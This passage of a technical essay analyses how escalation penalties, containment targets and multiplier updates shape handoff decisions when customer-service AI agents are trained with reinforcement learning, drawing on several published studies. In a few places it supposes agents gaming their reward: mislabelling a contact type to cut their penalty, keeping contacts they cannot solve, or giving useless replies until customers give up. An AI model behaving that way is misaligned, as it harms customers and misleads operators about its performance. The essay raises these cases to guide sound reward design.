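The λ × H part is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect any decision. The rest adds λ to the cost of each handoff. The agent should therefore hand over when

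(1 − p) × c_w > c_h + λ, which is the same as p < 1 − (c_h + λ) ÷ c_w.

This is the break-even rule with a higher penalty. If the target were 60%, the cap would be 40 handoffs per 100 contacts. The agent would make only 34, so λ would be zero and the penalty would stay at $12. To make the agent use all 40, the operator would have to add a bonus of $1.47 per handoff, which would waste money. A containment target should therefore be a minimum, not an exact figure.

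The same rule appears in research on classifiers that can decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that setting a cost for each declined case and requiring a minimum share of answered cases lead to the same kind of rule, a single cutoff on expected loss. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) extends this to cases where the person who takes over can also be wrong. With a cap on handoffs, the best rule subtracts a fixed multiple of the capped quantity from the benefit of each choice, and here that multiple is λ.

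When staff can also fail, the agent should give scarce handoffs to the contacts where staff add the most, which are not always the ones it is least likely to solve. If the agent has a 30% chance of solving one contact and staff have a 40% chance, handing it over avoids $4 of expected failure cost. If the agent has a 55% chance of solving a second contact and staff have a 95% chance, handing it over avoids $16. The second contact should get the handoff, even though the agent is more likely to solve it than the first.

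A penalty can't reliably split a group of contacts tied at the same chance of success. In the earlier set of 100 contacts, 20 had a 30% chance and another 20 had a 60% chance. A 70% target allows 30 handoffs, so the agent should hand over all 20 contacts in the 30% group and half of the 60% group. But the agent hands over the whole 60% group if the penalty is below $16 and keeps the whole group if it is above $16. At exactly $16, it has no reason to prefer either. Both papers solve this by choosing at random among tied contacts. With thousands of contacts and finely graded probabilities, ties are rare enough to ignore.

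### What the targets cost

| | Costs alone | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 65.7% | 80% | 90% |
| Extra charge (λ) | $0 | $4.61 | $9.43 |
| Escalation penalty | $12.00 | $16.61 | $21.43 |
| Break-even threshold | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Contacts failed | 8.7% | 13.8% | 18.5% |
| Staff cost per contact | $4.12 | $2.40 | $1.20 |
| Failure cost per contact | $3.48 | $5.51 | $7.39 |
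| Total cost per contact | $7.60 | $7.91 | $8.59 |

The totals leave out λ because the operator doesn't pay it to anyone. It exists only in the agent's reward.

The 80% target saves $1.72 per contact in staff time but adds $2.03 in failure costs. A manager who sees only the staff budget would count it as a success, and the 90% target as a bigger one, because it cuts staff spending by 71%. But the share of customers left without a solution more than doubles.

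Each further point of containment costs more than the last. Raising containment from 65.7% to 80% removes about 14 handoffs per 100 contacts, at an average cost of $2.17 per handoff removed. Raising it from 80% to 90% costs $6.83 per handoff removed, because the agent has to keep contacts it has only about an even chance of solving.

### What a target assumes about costs

The calculation can also be reversed to find the costs that would justify a given target. If t is the threshold at which the agent just meets the target, the target is optimal when the staff cost is (1 − t) × c_w or the failure cost is c_h ÷ (1 − t). Managers can compare these figures with their own estimates of the two costs.

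| Containment target | Staff cost that would justify it | Or failure cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 65.7% | $12.00 | $40.00 |
| 80% | $16.61 | $28.90 |
| 90% | $21.43 | $22.39 |

At the example's wage and occupancy, a handoff would have to take 25 minutes of work instead of 18 to cost $16.61 in staff time, and 32 minutes to cost $21.43. The operator can check its activity logs to see whether handoffs take that long. Typical wage differences are too small to justify either target.

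The failure cost is more debatable because it includes a guess that 2% of customers leave after a failed contact. If the rest of the $40 is right, the 80% target implies that about 0.9% leave, and the 90% target implies about 0.25%. A manager could reasonably defend 0.9%, but few operators have the evidence to defend 0.25%.

These implied costs hold only for the current agent and mix of contacts. Suppose a better model raises the agent's chances of success, so that the share of contacts with a chance below x falls from x³ to x⁵. Costs alone then give 83.2% containment, which exceeds the 80% target, so the target no longer adds to the penalty.

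### How training finds the extra charge

An operator whose agent gives reliable probabilities can calculate λ directly by sorting, say, 10,000 recent contacts by the agent's chance of success and finding the value that 20% of them fall below. With that many contacts, chance variation in the handoff rate is only about 0.4 percentage points. Charusaie and Samadi prove that the capped rate moves in only one direction as the multiplier rises, so a simple search is enough when the direct calculation isn't practical.

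An agent that never states a probability needs another method. The usual one adjusts λ during training, so that it becomes what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "a learned price of constraint violation". After each batch of practice contacts, the training program compares the handoff rate with the cap:

new λ = old λ + K × (handoff rate − H), but never below zero.

K sets the size of the step. With K at $20 and a cap of 20%, a first batch with 34.3% handoffs raises λ from zero to $2.86. If the agent adjusted fully at once, its handoff rate would drop to 24.8%. The next step would raise λ to $3.83 and cut the rate to 22.1%. With further steps, λ would gradually approach $4.61.

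Real agents adjust more slowly. The handoff rate might still be 28% when λ reaches $4.61, so λ keeps rising. λ starts to fall only once the rate is below 20%, and by then it is too high. The agent hands over too few contacts for a while, λ drops too far, and the cycle can repeat. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommends updating the policy quickly and λ slowly, which gives the agent time to respond but keeps the handoff rate over the cap for longer.

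Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, instead adjust λ with a PID controller, a tool from control engineering that can keep an oven at a set temperature. The controller combines three responses to an error. The integral part adds up past errors, which is all the simple update does. The proportional part depends on the current error, so it shrinks as soon as the handoff rate starts to fall. The derivative part responds to a rising rate, so it can raise λ before the agent exceeds the cap.

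Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal while limiting their contact with hazards. The simple update overshot or oscillated in most environments. Adding the proportional part removed most of the oscillation, and the robots still did well at their main task. A much larger K also stopped the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots performed worse.

Small batches make λ noisy under any of these methods. In a batch of 128 contacts, an agent with a true handoff rate of 20% will often have a measured rate of 16% or 24% by chance. For this reason, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the measurements that fed the proportional and derivative parts.

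GRPO, the training method described earlier, subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If the program subtracts λ from the reward before these steps, changing λ also changes the standard deviation, and with it the weight of everything else in the reward. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava and running low on battery no more than 1% of the time. With the penalties subtracted first, as is usual, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small.

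Standardizing the reward and each capped behavior separately, and only then applying the multipliers, gave better results. The two rates rose towards their caps, so the agent used the room the caps allowed. In a driving test with a 99% target for staying on the drivable area, standardizing separately reached 92.8%, compared with 88.7% for the usual method.

Under the separate method, λ is no longer a dollar amount but a multiplier that weighs standard deviations against each other. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original problem. The bank could still meet its 80% target this way, but the final λ would not be $4.61. To learn what the target costs, the bank would have to estimate the agent's chance of success on the contacts the agent only just keeps.

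### When no penalty can meet the target

Suppose a quarter of the bank's customers ask for a person, and the operator exempts those requests from the penalty. The handoff rate can't fall below 25%, so an 80% containment target is impossible. The rate exceeds the 20% cap by at least 5 points after every batch, so λ rises by at least $1 each time. Once λ passes $28, the full penalty is above $40, and the agent learns to keep every customer who hasn't asked for a person, including those it can't help. Even then, λ keeps rising because the handoff rate is still above the cap.

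*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that the multiplier grows to infinity when no policy can satisfy the limit. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can ruin training. They gave a simulated video-game character an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one three-quarters of the way through training. By then the multiplier was so large that learning had become unstable, and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the weights on the main task and the limits to add up to one.

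A ceiling on λ is simpler, and the operator can set it at the most extra it would pay to avoid a handoff. With a ceiling of $8, the penalty never exceeds $20, so the agent has no reason to keep a contact with less than a 50% chance of success. On the example's spread of contacts, this gives at most 87.5% containment, 2.5 points short of a 90% target for the bank. If λ stays at its ceiling, meeting the target would cost more than the operator was willing to pay, and someone has to decide whether to change the target or the ceiling.

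### A test with vouchers

The closest published test on a customer-service agent comes from the delivery company Meituan. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called InteractCS-RL to train agents to handle food-delivery complaints from customers played by language models. They limited vouchers rather than handoffs. The agent could offer at most one voucher per conversation, and the researchers wanted it to offer one in no more than 30% of conversations. The agent's reward combined the customer's satisfaction with a score for the quality of each reply, minus λ if it offered a voucher.

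The researchers compared four ways of setting λ for their smaller agent. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| How λ was set | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| One fixed value | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Simple update | 34.5% | — |
| PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The PID controller came closest to the cap and had the highest satisfaction. However, each test used only 80 simulated customers and was run three times, so the gap between 30.8% and 34.5% could be due to chance. A cap also should not make better service possible, because an agent with no penalty can do everything the capped agent does. The extra 0.14 points of satisfaction probably come from differences in how training went, or from chance.

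Gao and colleagues' result supports the conclusion that this fixed penalty was too high, but not their broader conclusion that a fixed penalty is too inflexible. The penalty pushed voucher use 5 points below the cap, and a lower one might have brought voucher use near 30% with happier customers. Under the theory above, if the mix of contacts is stable, some fixed penalty gives the same rule as a well-adjusted λ, apart from ties.

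With a controller, nobody has to search for that value, which matters more when there are several limits. When Roy and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties for a single easy limit, many of them worked. With two limits, only 2 of 49 combinations gave good results, and with three, none of 343 did. An operator with one cap on handoffs can probably find a suitable fixed penalty in a few training runs.

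A controller can keep an agent within a cap during training, but the agent can still exceed it afterwards. The figures in the table come from a test with many uncooperative customers. With easier customers, the same agent gave vouchers in 34.6% of conversations, well over the cap. Its behavior was fixed after training, so λ could no longer correct it. A larger agent did better, with 27.5% and 28.7%.

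The researchers also compared caps of 20% and 30%. Under the 30% cap, λ rose sharply once, early in training, then stayed low while voucher use settled around 28%. Under the 20% cap, the agent drifted back towards more vouchers, so λ rose sharply again. An operator that reads λ as a price should therefore not rely on its value at a single moment.

Meituan's reward has no separate charge for what a voucher costs, so λ is the whole penalty. If an operator copied this design for handoffs and left out the $12 staff cost, λ would rise to $16.61 under a 20% cap, and the agent would behave the same. But with the better model described above, λ would settle at $11.01, below the real staff cost, and the agent would hand off the full 20% even though costs alone justify only 16.8%. The operator should therefore keep c_h in the reward and let λ cover only the rest.

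### Whether the reasons for a target hold up

The best argument for a target is that the operator can't hire. Suppose the bank has 1,000 contacts a day and ten staff who can each take 20 handoffs in an eight-hour shift. Staffing therefore limits the bank to 200 handoffs a day, fewer than the 343 under the break-even rule, and λ measures the cost of that shortage. An eleventh person would earn $240 a day and reduce the bank's other costs by about $325, a net saving of $85.

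But a percentage is a poor way to express this limit. On a day with 1,500 contacts, an 80% target allows 300 handoffs, which is 100 more than the staff can take. On a day with 600 contacts, it allows only 120, and the agent keeps customers it may not be able to help while staff sit idle. A limit on the number of handoffs would work better, and a penalty that rises and falls with the queue would be better still. An operator that already charges for the queue should not add a separately calculated $4.61, because both charges reflect the same staff shortage.

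A second reason is that contracts can charge for missing the target. Suppose a company runs support for the bank, bears all the costs in the example and pays a $20,000 fee for each month that containment is below the target. With 50,000 contacts a month, meeting an 80% target costs about $15,500 in extra failures, net of the staff time saved, so the company should meet it. Meeting a 90% target costs about $49,700, so the company should pay the fee instead. If the bank bears the cost of failed contacts and the company bears only the staff cost, the company gains from raising containment even without a fee, so the contract should also charge it for failures.

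Managers may also set a target because they suspect that $12 is too low. It leaves out the cost of recruiting staff and the strain on people who receive only difficult contacts. These missing costs would have to add up to $4.61 per handoff to justify an 80% target. If they came to $2, the best containment rate would be 72.5%. Adding an estimate of these costs to c_h is better than guessing a target, because other people can check the estimate.

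A containment target also adds more cost when contacts become harder. Suppose the bank launches a confusing new product, and the share of contacts that the AI agent has less than an x chance of resolving rises to x². With a $12 penalty, handoffs rise to 49% and the average cost is $8.76. Holding containment at 80% would take a $22.11 penalty and raise the average cost to $10.12. The target now adds $1.36 per contact instead of 31 cents, at a time when more customers need a person.

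That comparison assumes the bank can find staff for all the extra handoffs at $12 each. If it can't, the fixed price would produce a very long queue, and a cap would do less damage. In general, a fixed price works better than a cap when each additional handoff costs about the same, and worse when the cost rises steeply past a certain point.

A high target can also prevent handoffs that work. In the Taobao experiment by Wang and colleagues, 44.1% of the agent's chats went to staff because of a technical problem. To meet an 80% target, the agent would have had to keep more than half of those chats, even if it handed off no others.

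### Why separate targets waste staff time

Some operators may want a target for each topic. Suppose half of the bank's contacts are address changes, which the agent handles well (a share x⁵ lies below x), and half are refund disputes, which it handles less well (a share x² lies below x). For simplicity, suppose also that a failure costs $40 and a handoff takes 18 minutes of staff work for both topics.

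| | Address changes | Refund disputes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate 80% targets** | | | |
| Escalation penalty | $12.00 | $22.11 | |
| Handoff rate | 16.8% | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Cost per contact | $5.88 | $10.12 | $8.00 |
| **One penalty for both** | | | |
| Escalation penalty | $17.61 | $17.61 | |
| Handoff rate | 5.5% | 31.3% | 18.4% |
| Cost per contact | $6.15 | $9.24 | $7.70 |

When address changes and disputes have separate containment targets, a minute of staff work costs the agent 67 cents on an address change and $1.23 on a dispute, although the same people handle both. As a result, the agent hands over an address change that it has a 69% chance of completing but keeps a dispute that it has only a 45% chance of solving. A single penalty moves staff time to the disputes and saves 30 cents per contact with the same number of handoffs.

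Environmental economists make the same argument about pollution. Hsu explains in *Prices versus quantities* that a price on each unit of emissions lowers the total cost of a reduction, because the polluters who can cut emissions most cheaply make most of the cuts. Here, the handoffs that cost the least to give up are mostly address changes.

Even when topics take different amounts of staff time, a cap on the number of handoffs adds the same λ to a 10-minute handoff as to a 30-minute one. If the bank is short of staff time, it should cap handoff minutes instead and charge λ by the minute. At 26 cents a minute, the 10-minute handoff would carry an extra $2.60 and the 30-minute one $7.80.

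Separate limits do make sense when separate teams handle the topics and can't cover for each other. If only five people are trained to handle disputes, a free hour on the address team doesn't help a customer with a missing refund, so the two teams' time should have different prices.

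## Putting the penalty into the training reward

GRPO, the agent's training method, scores each attempt at a contact against the average of several attempts at the same contact. The effect of a $12 escalation penalty on the agent's weights therefore depends on how the other attempts turned out.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the agent attempts the missing-refund contact four times. It solves the contact twice, fails once and hands over once. The average reward is −$13 with a $12 penalty, and −$15.36 with the $21.43 penalty that met the 90% target in the previous section.

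| Attempt | Reward at $12 | Against the average | Reward at $21.43 | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | $0 | +13 | $0 | +15.36 |
| Solved | $0 | +13 | $0 | +15.36 |
| Failed | −$40 | −27 | −$40 | −24.64 |
| Handed over | −$12 | +1 | −$21.43 | −6.07 |

Training pushes the agent towards attempts that score above the average and away from those that score below it. The push is stronger the further the score is from the average, up to a limit that keeps each update small. Training slightly encourages the handoff when the penalty is $12 and discourages it when the penalty is $21.43.

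A little algebra shows where the +1 comes from. The handoff's score is

share of attempts that kept the contact × (failure rate among those attempts × c_w − penalty),

which here is ¾ × (⅓ × $40 − $12) = $1. The expression in brackets is the break-even rule, with the agent's own failure rate in place of 1 − p. This is why an agent trained on the three-outcome reward never has to state a probability.

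Three attempts are a small sample, though. If the agent has an 85% chance of solving the contact, at least one of three attempts will fail in 39% of groups, and in those groups training will encourage a handoff that isn't worth $12. These errors cancel over many groups, and the handoff's average score is −4.50.

Every message in an attempt also gets the same score. A handoff at the second message and one at the tenth both cost $12, so the agent doesn't learn from this reward to hand over sooner. It would learn that from the separate deduction for frustrating a customer, described earlier.

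### What dividing by the spread does to the dollars

Standard GRPO then divides each score by the group's standard deviation. In the first case above, the standard deviation is about $16.34, so +13, −27 and +1 become +0.80, −1.65 and +0.06. Losing the dollar units is harmless, but the divisor varies from group to group, which is a problem.

When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the prices from the scores. In a group with three handoffs and one failure that cost $28 more than handing over, the failure scores −1.73. It would score the same if it had cost $4,000. In a group with three solved attempts and one needless handoff that wasted $12, the handoff also scores −1.73.

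This also moves the threshold. With three handoffs and one kept attempt, each handoff scores −0.58 if the kept attempt succeeds and +0.58 if it fails. These scores average to zero when the chance of success is 50%, whatever the prices. With one handoff and three kept attempts, the break-even chance is about 58% instead of 70%, so the agent behaves as if the $12 penalty were nearly $17. With one handoff in eight attempts, it is 64%.

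*MDP-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to follow several instructions at once, lists the general problem among the flaws of standard GRPO. When the spread of rewards is small, dividing by it inflates minor differences. Girgis and colleagues derive the resulting distortion of a penalty, whose effective weight is its nominal weight times its own spread, divided by the spread of the whole reward. As the previous section explained, their remedy does not preserve the dollar scale.

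Stoianov and colleagues leave out the division when they train their referral-support agent, so that a contact doesn't gain weight just because its scores are close together. An operator with prices in dollars should probably do the same. The operator can then divide every reward by one fixed number, such as 40, to keep the updates to a manageable size.

### When every attempt ends the same way

If all four attempts end in a handoff, each earns −$12, the average is −$12 and every score is zero. Raising the penalty to $50 would still leave every score at zero. The scores are also zero if all four attempts fail, so the agent doesn't learn that a handoff would have saved $28. *MDP-GRPO* points out that standard GRPO doesn't distinguish a group of complete successes from a group of complete failures.

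The penalty therefore changes behavior slowly when an agent almost always or almost never hands over. If an agent hands over a hopeless contact 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight will include a handoff, and if it hands over 99% of the time, 92% of groups will contain nothing but handoffs.

Agents do fall into such habits. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a support agent for Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service. The researchers tried preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses, on a small set of corrected mistakes. The agent began handing over immediately and passed only 15.1% of its simulated cases. This training didn't use GRPO, but a GRPO run that started from that agent would have had very few examples of it keeping a contact to learn from.

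*MDP-GRPO* varies the randomness of the attempts so that fewer groups have identical scores, and adds a second reference point besides the group average. For a support operator, the natural reference point is the price of a handoff, −$12. Measured against it, a solved attempt scores +12 and a failed one −28, so a group of four failures still teaches the agent to avoid what it did. Four handoffs would still score zero, so the program would have to make the agent continue in some attempts instead of handing off.

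### The T-Tech agent's rule for handoffs

Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech built an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral program, such as when a bonus will arrive. It can look up records but can't change them. They trained it on 4,270 past conversations, with eight attempts at each. The reward includes no explicit penalty for a handoff.

The reward runs from 0 to 1. For a text reply, its main part is

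precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage).

Precision measures how well the evidence the agent looked up supports the facts in its reply. Coverage measures how much of the verified content in the original staff reply also appears in the agent's reply, and it drops if the agent's reply misses what the customer wanted. A fully supported reply that covers half of that content earns 0.65. The reward adds up to 0.2 for consulting the right documents and cuts the total for broken rules and overlong attempts.

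A handoff earns a reward only if the customer's latest message matches a list of phrases that ask for a person, or if the contact needs no document search and none of the eight attempts looked up the customer's records. Even then, it earns less if another attempt produced a higher-scoring text reply.

On this scale a handoff's reward is also its break-even threshold, so a handoff that fails the checks has a threshold of zero, the same threshold that a $40 penalty gives in the bank's example. In practice the rule is harsher than a $40 penalty, because even poor replies earn some reward. For example, a reply with a precision of 0.5 that covers none of the verified content earns 0.15. For a handoff that passes, the penalty depends on how good the other seven attempts were.

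The second check is a rough test of whether the agent had anything to work with, and it can give the wrong result. The agent's instructions tell it to hand over requests that need powers it lacks and disputes it can't settle. But if it sensibly checks the customer's record first, the handoff earns zero unless the customer has asked for one. A single lookup in any of the eight attempts has the same effect on handoffs in the other seven.

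Customers who ask for a person get better treatment, but they aren't exempt. A message like "is anybody reading this?" may not match the list, and a good text reply in the same group lowers the credit for transferring the customer. The coverage term works in the opposite direction by capping the main part of a reply's reward at 0.3 if the reply entirely misses what the customer wanted.

### What the T-Tech results show

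Stoianov and colleagues first compared rewards on 500 conversations that the company's old scripted bot had passed to staff. Rewarding precision alone made the agent more evasive. It met the customer's need in 61.8% of cases, compared with 68.3% when the reward also credited coverage. However, a judging model flagged fewer of its replies for unsupported claims or broken rules (24.8% against 32.5%).

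They also compared the final agent with an agent trained by supervised fine-tuning to copy filtered transcripts from GPT-5.5. The last two rows come from a nine-day live trial with about 3,800 customers per agent.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a text answer | 60.2% | 88.9% |
| Answers flagged | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Cases where the customer's need was met | 80.4% | 71.5% |
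| Containment, live | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Critical errors, live | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The GRPO agent answered many more requests but met the customer's need less often. Some of that 9-point fall could be under-escalation, because the judge marks the agent down for ignoring a customer's request for a person. But the judge also marks it down for irrelevant answers, unnecessary questions and failing to acknowledge anger, and the score doesn't separate these failures.

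How often the agent answered depended on the starting model as well as the reward. With the same reward, the agent gave text answers in 88.9% of cases when GRPO started from the original model and 77.0% when it started from the fine-tuned one. Training lasted only 40 steps, so the agent kept some of its earlier behavior. An operator that gives two different models the same penalty may see a similar gap in their handoff rates.

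The rise in containment mentioned at the start comes from an eight-day randomized test that compared the GRPO agent with the scripted bot on about 17,500 conversations each.

| | Scripted bot | GRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Staff time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
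| Customers' average rating (of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conversations with a request for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |

Staff time per customer fell by 30.4%. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, below the company's limit of 5%. The small drop in ratings could be due to chance.

The savings were smaller than one would expect from the containment rate. The share of conversations that reached staff fell by 48%, but staff time per conversation fell by only 34%, so the remaining handoffs took about a quarter longer on average. This would happen if the agent had stopped handing off the easier conversations. The gap in repeat contacts also narrowed from 5.2 points at 48 hours to 2.9 points at five days, so some customers came back later rather than not at all.

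The reward probably contributed little to the extra containment. The fine-tuned agent achieved most of it without GRPO, and GPT-5.5 reached 85.2% in the live trial with no training for the task, slightly more than the GRPO agent. Stoianov and colleagues did not test the final reward with and without the handoff rule, so the rule's effect is unknown. The clearer benefit of GRPO was accuracy. Reviewers found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the GRPO agent's answers, compared with 5.0% of the fine-tuned agent's.

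After launch, weekly containment rose to between 84.4% and 87.8%. Ratings were about 4.1, lower than in the test, and reviewers found errors in 12.1% of consultations, up from 9.3%. A change in the mix of customers could explain this pattern, but so could an agent that had begun to keep contacts it should have escalated.

### Rewards that leave handoffs out

Other support agents have cut handoffs without being rewarded for it. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent at ByteDance with GRPO. The rewards covered dialogue quality, company policy, tool use, risky statements and invented facts, but not handoffs. In live tests on two services, the rate at which staff took over fell by 6.1% and 7.1%, while the share of sessions that customers marked as resolved rose by 28.9% and 18.4%.

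Microsoft had taken a similar approach in 2019. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company used a one-step form of reinforcement learning to choose its support bot's response to a customer's description of a problem. The bot could start a solution, ask a yes-or-no question, offer a list of topics or say that it didn't understand. The main reward was the customer's answer to a question about whether the bot had helped. The researchers also recorded escalation as a negative signal, since it adds to the cost of running a call center, but they only monitored it.

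A follow-up paper, *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021), reports that the rate of solved problems rose by more than 12% and escalations fell by more than 4%, both in relative terms. The first figure covers only customers who answered the survey.

A better agent needs fewer handoffs at any threshold, so these results don't show whether the agents handed over the right contacts. The penalty matters for contacts near the threshold, but quality scores and survey answers don't include the $12 cost of a handoff.

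Jiang and colleagues don't use a numerical reward. In their final method, another AI model reviews the agent's live conversations, finds the agent's first wrong decision in each failed conversation and supplies a correction for the agent to learn from. Five rounds cut the rate of confirmed failures in simulated cases from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the agent was meant to replace. They monitor the escalation rate but don't aim to lower it, since an appropriate handoff is a correct outcome. This approach works where a written procedure specifies when to hand over, but someone still has to weigh the costs in cases the procedure doesn't cover.

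### Predicting handoffs before language models

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers mostly used a separate program to monitor the chat and predict when to hand it off. *Time to Transfer* trained one on 7,500 Taobao conversations about clothing and makeup, with each message labeled "normal" or "transferable". Training penalized needless and missed transfers equally.

The researchers considered costs only when they graded the predictions. Their measure gives partial credit for a transfer close to the right message, and one setting controls whether late transfers score lower than early ones. With that setting at zero and the strictest tolerance, a transfer one message too early or too late scores 0.61. If the operator sets it to 0.5 because customers' experience matters more than staff time, the early transfer scores 0.72 and the late one scores 0.37.

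In *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022) included cost in training by adding a term for the staff time that predicted transfers would use. They set the cost of one message to 1 instead of a sum of money, so a separate weight determined how much the term mattered.

They report lower labor costs at about the same accuracy, but they measure wasted labor as the share of the program's mistakes that were needless transfers. If the number of mistakes stays the same, a fall in that share means the program made fewer needless transfers but missed more necessary ones. Without a failure cost, there is no way to tell whether that change saved money.

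### Where each way of encoding the price breaks

A flat penalty is the easiest to explain and check. It suits an operator whose contacts are similar, but not one that handles both delivery queries and blocked cards.

Varying the prices by type of request fixes this, provided that both the penalty and the failure cost vary. The type must come from bank records or a separate classifier, not from the agent. If the agent's own label sets the prices, it can learn to label a blocked card as a delivery query. For a contact with a 50% chance of success, that cuts the expected cost of keeping the contact from $45 to $5.

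Rare types of contact need extra examples in training. Jiang and colleagues found that a single scenario made up 37.8% of conversations in an early sample, and they divided their initial training data more evenly. Evening out the mix is sensible when the penalty is fixed. But if the operator adjusts the penalty during training to meet a containment target, the agent will meet the target on the training mix and may miss it with real customers.

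An eligibility rule can also be separate from the reward. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a customer-service model proposes a handoff, and a fixed program allows or blocks it. The program counts clarifying questions and requests for a person, so one request may not be enough. Under Microsoft's rule, by contrast, once a customer asked for a person, the bot could only hand off the conversation.

Karampatziakis and colleagues also explain why such a rule should remove forbidden options from the agent's list before it chooses. If another program overrules the agent afterwards, the logs contain actions the agent didn't choose, and the agent learns from noisy data in its next round of training.

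The weakness of any eligibility rule is its sharp cutoff, because a handoff that barely qualifies may receive little penalty while one that barely misses is penalized as much as a failure. Rules suit duties, such as honoring a request for a person, and a per-handoff penalty suits the remaining contacts. Staff can help draft the rules. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) tested an assistant that suggests each step to staff, who accepted 91.7% of the transfers it proposed. That is good evidence against over-escalation, but the acceptance rate doesn't account for transfers the assistant should have proposed and didn't.

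The fourth option is to maximize containment subject to a limit on errors. T-Tech set this kind of goal for its live system, with the 5% limit on critical errors, but used the limit as a test for release, not as part of the reward. An operator could build the limit into training by adjusting a penalty for errors, as was done for handoffs in the previous section. The table applies such limits to the same distribution of contacts used in that section.

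| Limit on failed contacts | Containment | Penalty that gives the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | $8.50 |
| 8.7% | 66% | $12.00 |
| 15% | 83% | $17.80 |

A limit on errors therefore implicitly puts a price on them. With a 5% limit, the bank would hand contacts to staff even when the staff time costs more than the failures avoided.

The definition of an error matters even more. T-Tech's agent was so far below its limit on critical errors that the limit barely constrained it. An agent trained to contain as many contacts as that limit allows could give accurate but useless replies until customers gave up. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy* counts a session as automated if the customer doesn't reply before a timeout, so each customer who gave up would raise the agent's score. The limit has to count unsolved contacts as well as wrong answers.

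### Customers who never lose patience

All four methods depend on practice contacts ending the way real ones would. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of solving a contact if the customer answers two more questions. A simulated customer always answers, so keeping the contact costs $8 on average. That is less than the $12 penalty for handing over, so the agent learns to keep it. If a fifth of real customers leave before the second question, the chance of success is only 64% and keeping the contact costs $14.40 on average. The agent will then keep contacts it should hand over, even though the penalty is correct.

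Jiang and colleagues built an unusually careful simulator. Its customers know only what a real customer would have seen, remember what the agent promised, and react to information such as a delivery record only after the agent has shared it. These rules don't control how soon the customers give up. The first version of the agent passed 93.0% of the simulated cases but trailed GPT-5.4 by 4.6 points in the share of real customers who were satisfied. The last version passed 94.1% and led GPT-5.4 by 1.7 points. The simulated pass rate thus rose by about one point while real customer satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 rose by about six, and the researchers warn against using simulated results to predict satisfaction.

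T-Tech trains its agent without simulated customers. It cuts each recorded conversation at the customer's latest message and scores only the agent's next move. This avoids the unrealistic patience of simulated customers, but the value of a question has to be estimated without seeing what it leads to. The reward caps precision at 0.6 for a reply without factual claims, so a plain question scores at least 0.4 below a perfect answer, before any bonus. On the bank's scale that is $16, more than the cost of a handoff and far more than the $1 delay in the earlier example.

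An operator with chat logs can do better by measuring how often customers leave after each additional question and making simulated customers leave at the same rate. Each departure should count as a $40 failure unless the records show that the agent had already solved the problem.

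## How containment targets push the penalty up in practice, and how to check it

An operator that derives the escalation penalty from a containment target has to raise it whenever the target goes up, while one that derives it from its costs needs to change it only when those costs change.

Suppose the bank's agent starts with the $12 penalty and 65.7% containment, and management asks for 70%. The team raises the penalty to $13.22, retrains the agent and meets the target. Management then treats 70% as normal and asks for another 5 points, and does the same every quarter. With the distribution of contacts from the section on targets, five rounds look like this:

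| Quarter | Target | Penalty needed | Staff cost saved per contact | Rise in total cost per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $13.22 | $0.52 | $0.03 |
| 2 | 75% | $14.80 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| 3 | 80% | $16.61 | $0.60 | $0.18 |
| 4 | 85% | $18.75 | $0.60 | $0.28 |
| 5 | 90% | $21.43 | $0.60 | $0.40 |

Judged by staff costs, the fifth round is as successful as the second, but it does four times as much damage to the total.

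The loop can also start from a real improvement. In the earlier example, a better model raised containment to 83% with the penalty still at $12. If management responds by asking for 88%, the team has to raise the penalty to $13.82.

Operators don't usually publish their penalties, so this sequence is a prediction from incentives. The pressure to raise containment is better documented. In Salesforce surveys cited by Calabrio, the share of companies tracking deflection, another name for containment, rose from 36% in 2018 to 67% in 2022. Ram Rajagopalan, who runs AI products for Zoom's contact-center business, said in Nicole's *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI* (2026) that many customers had measured only containment until 12 to 18 months earlier. Zoom sells a product built around resolution, so he has a reason to describe the market this way.

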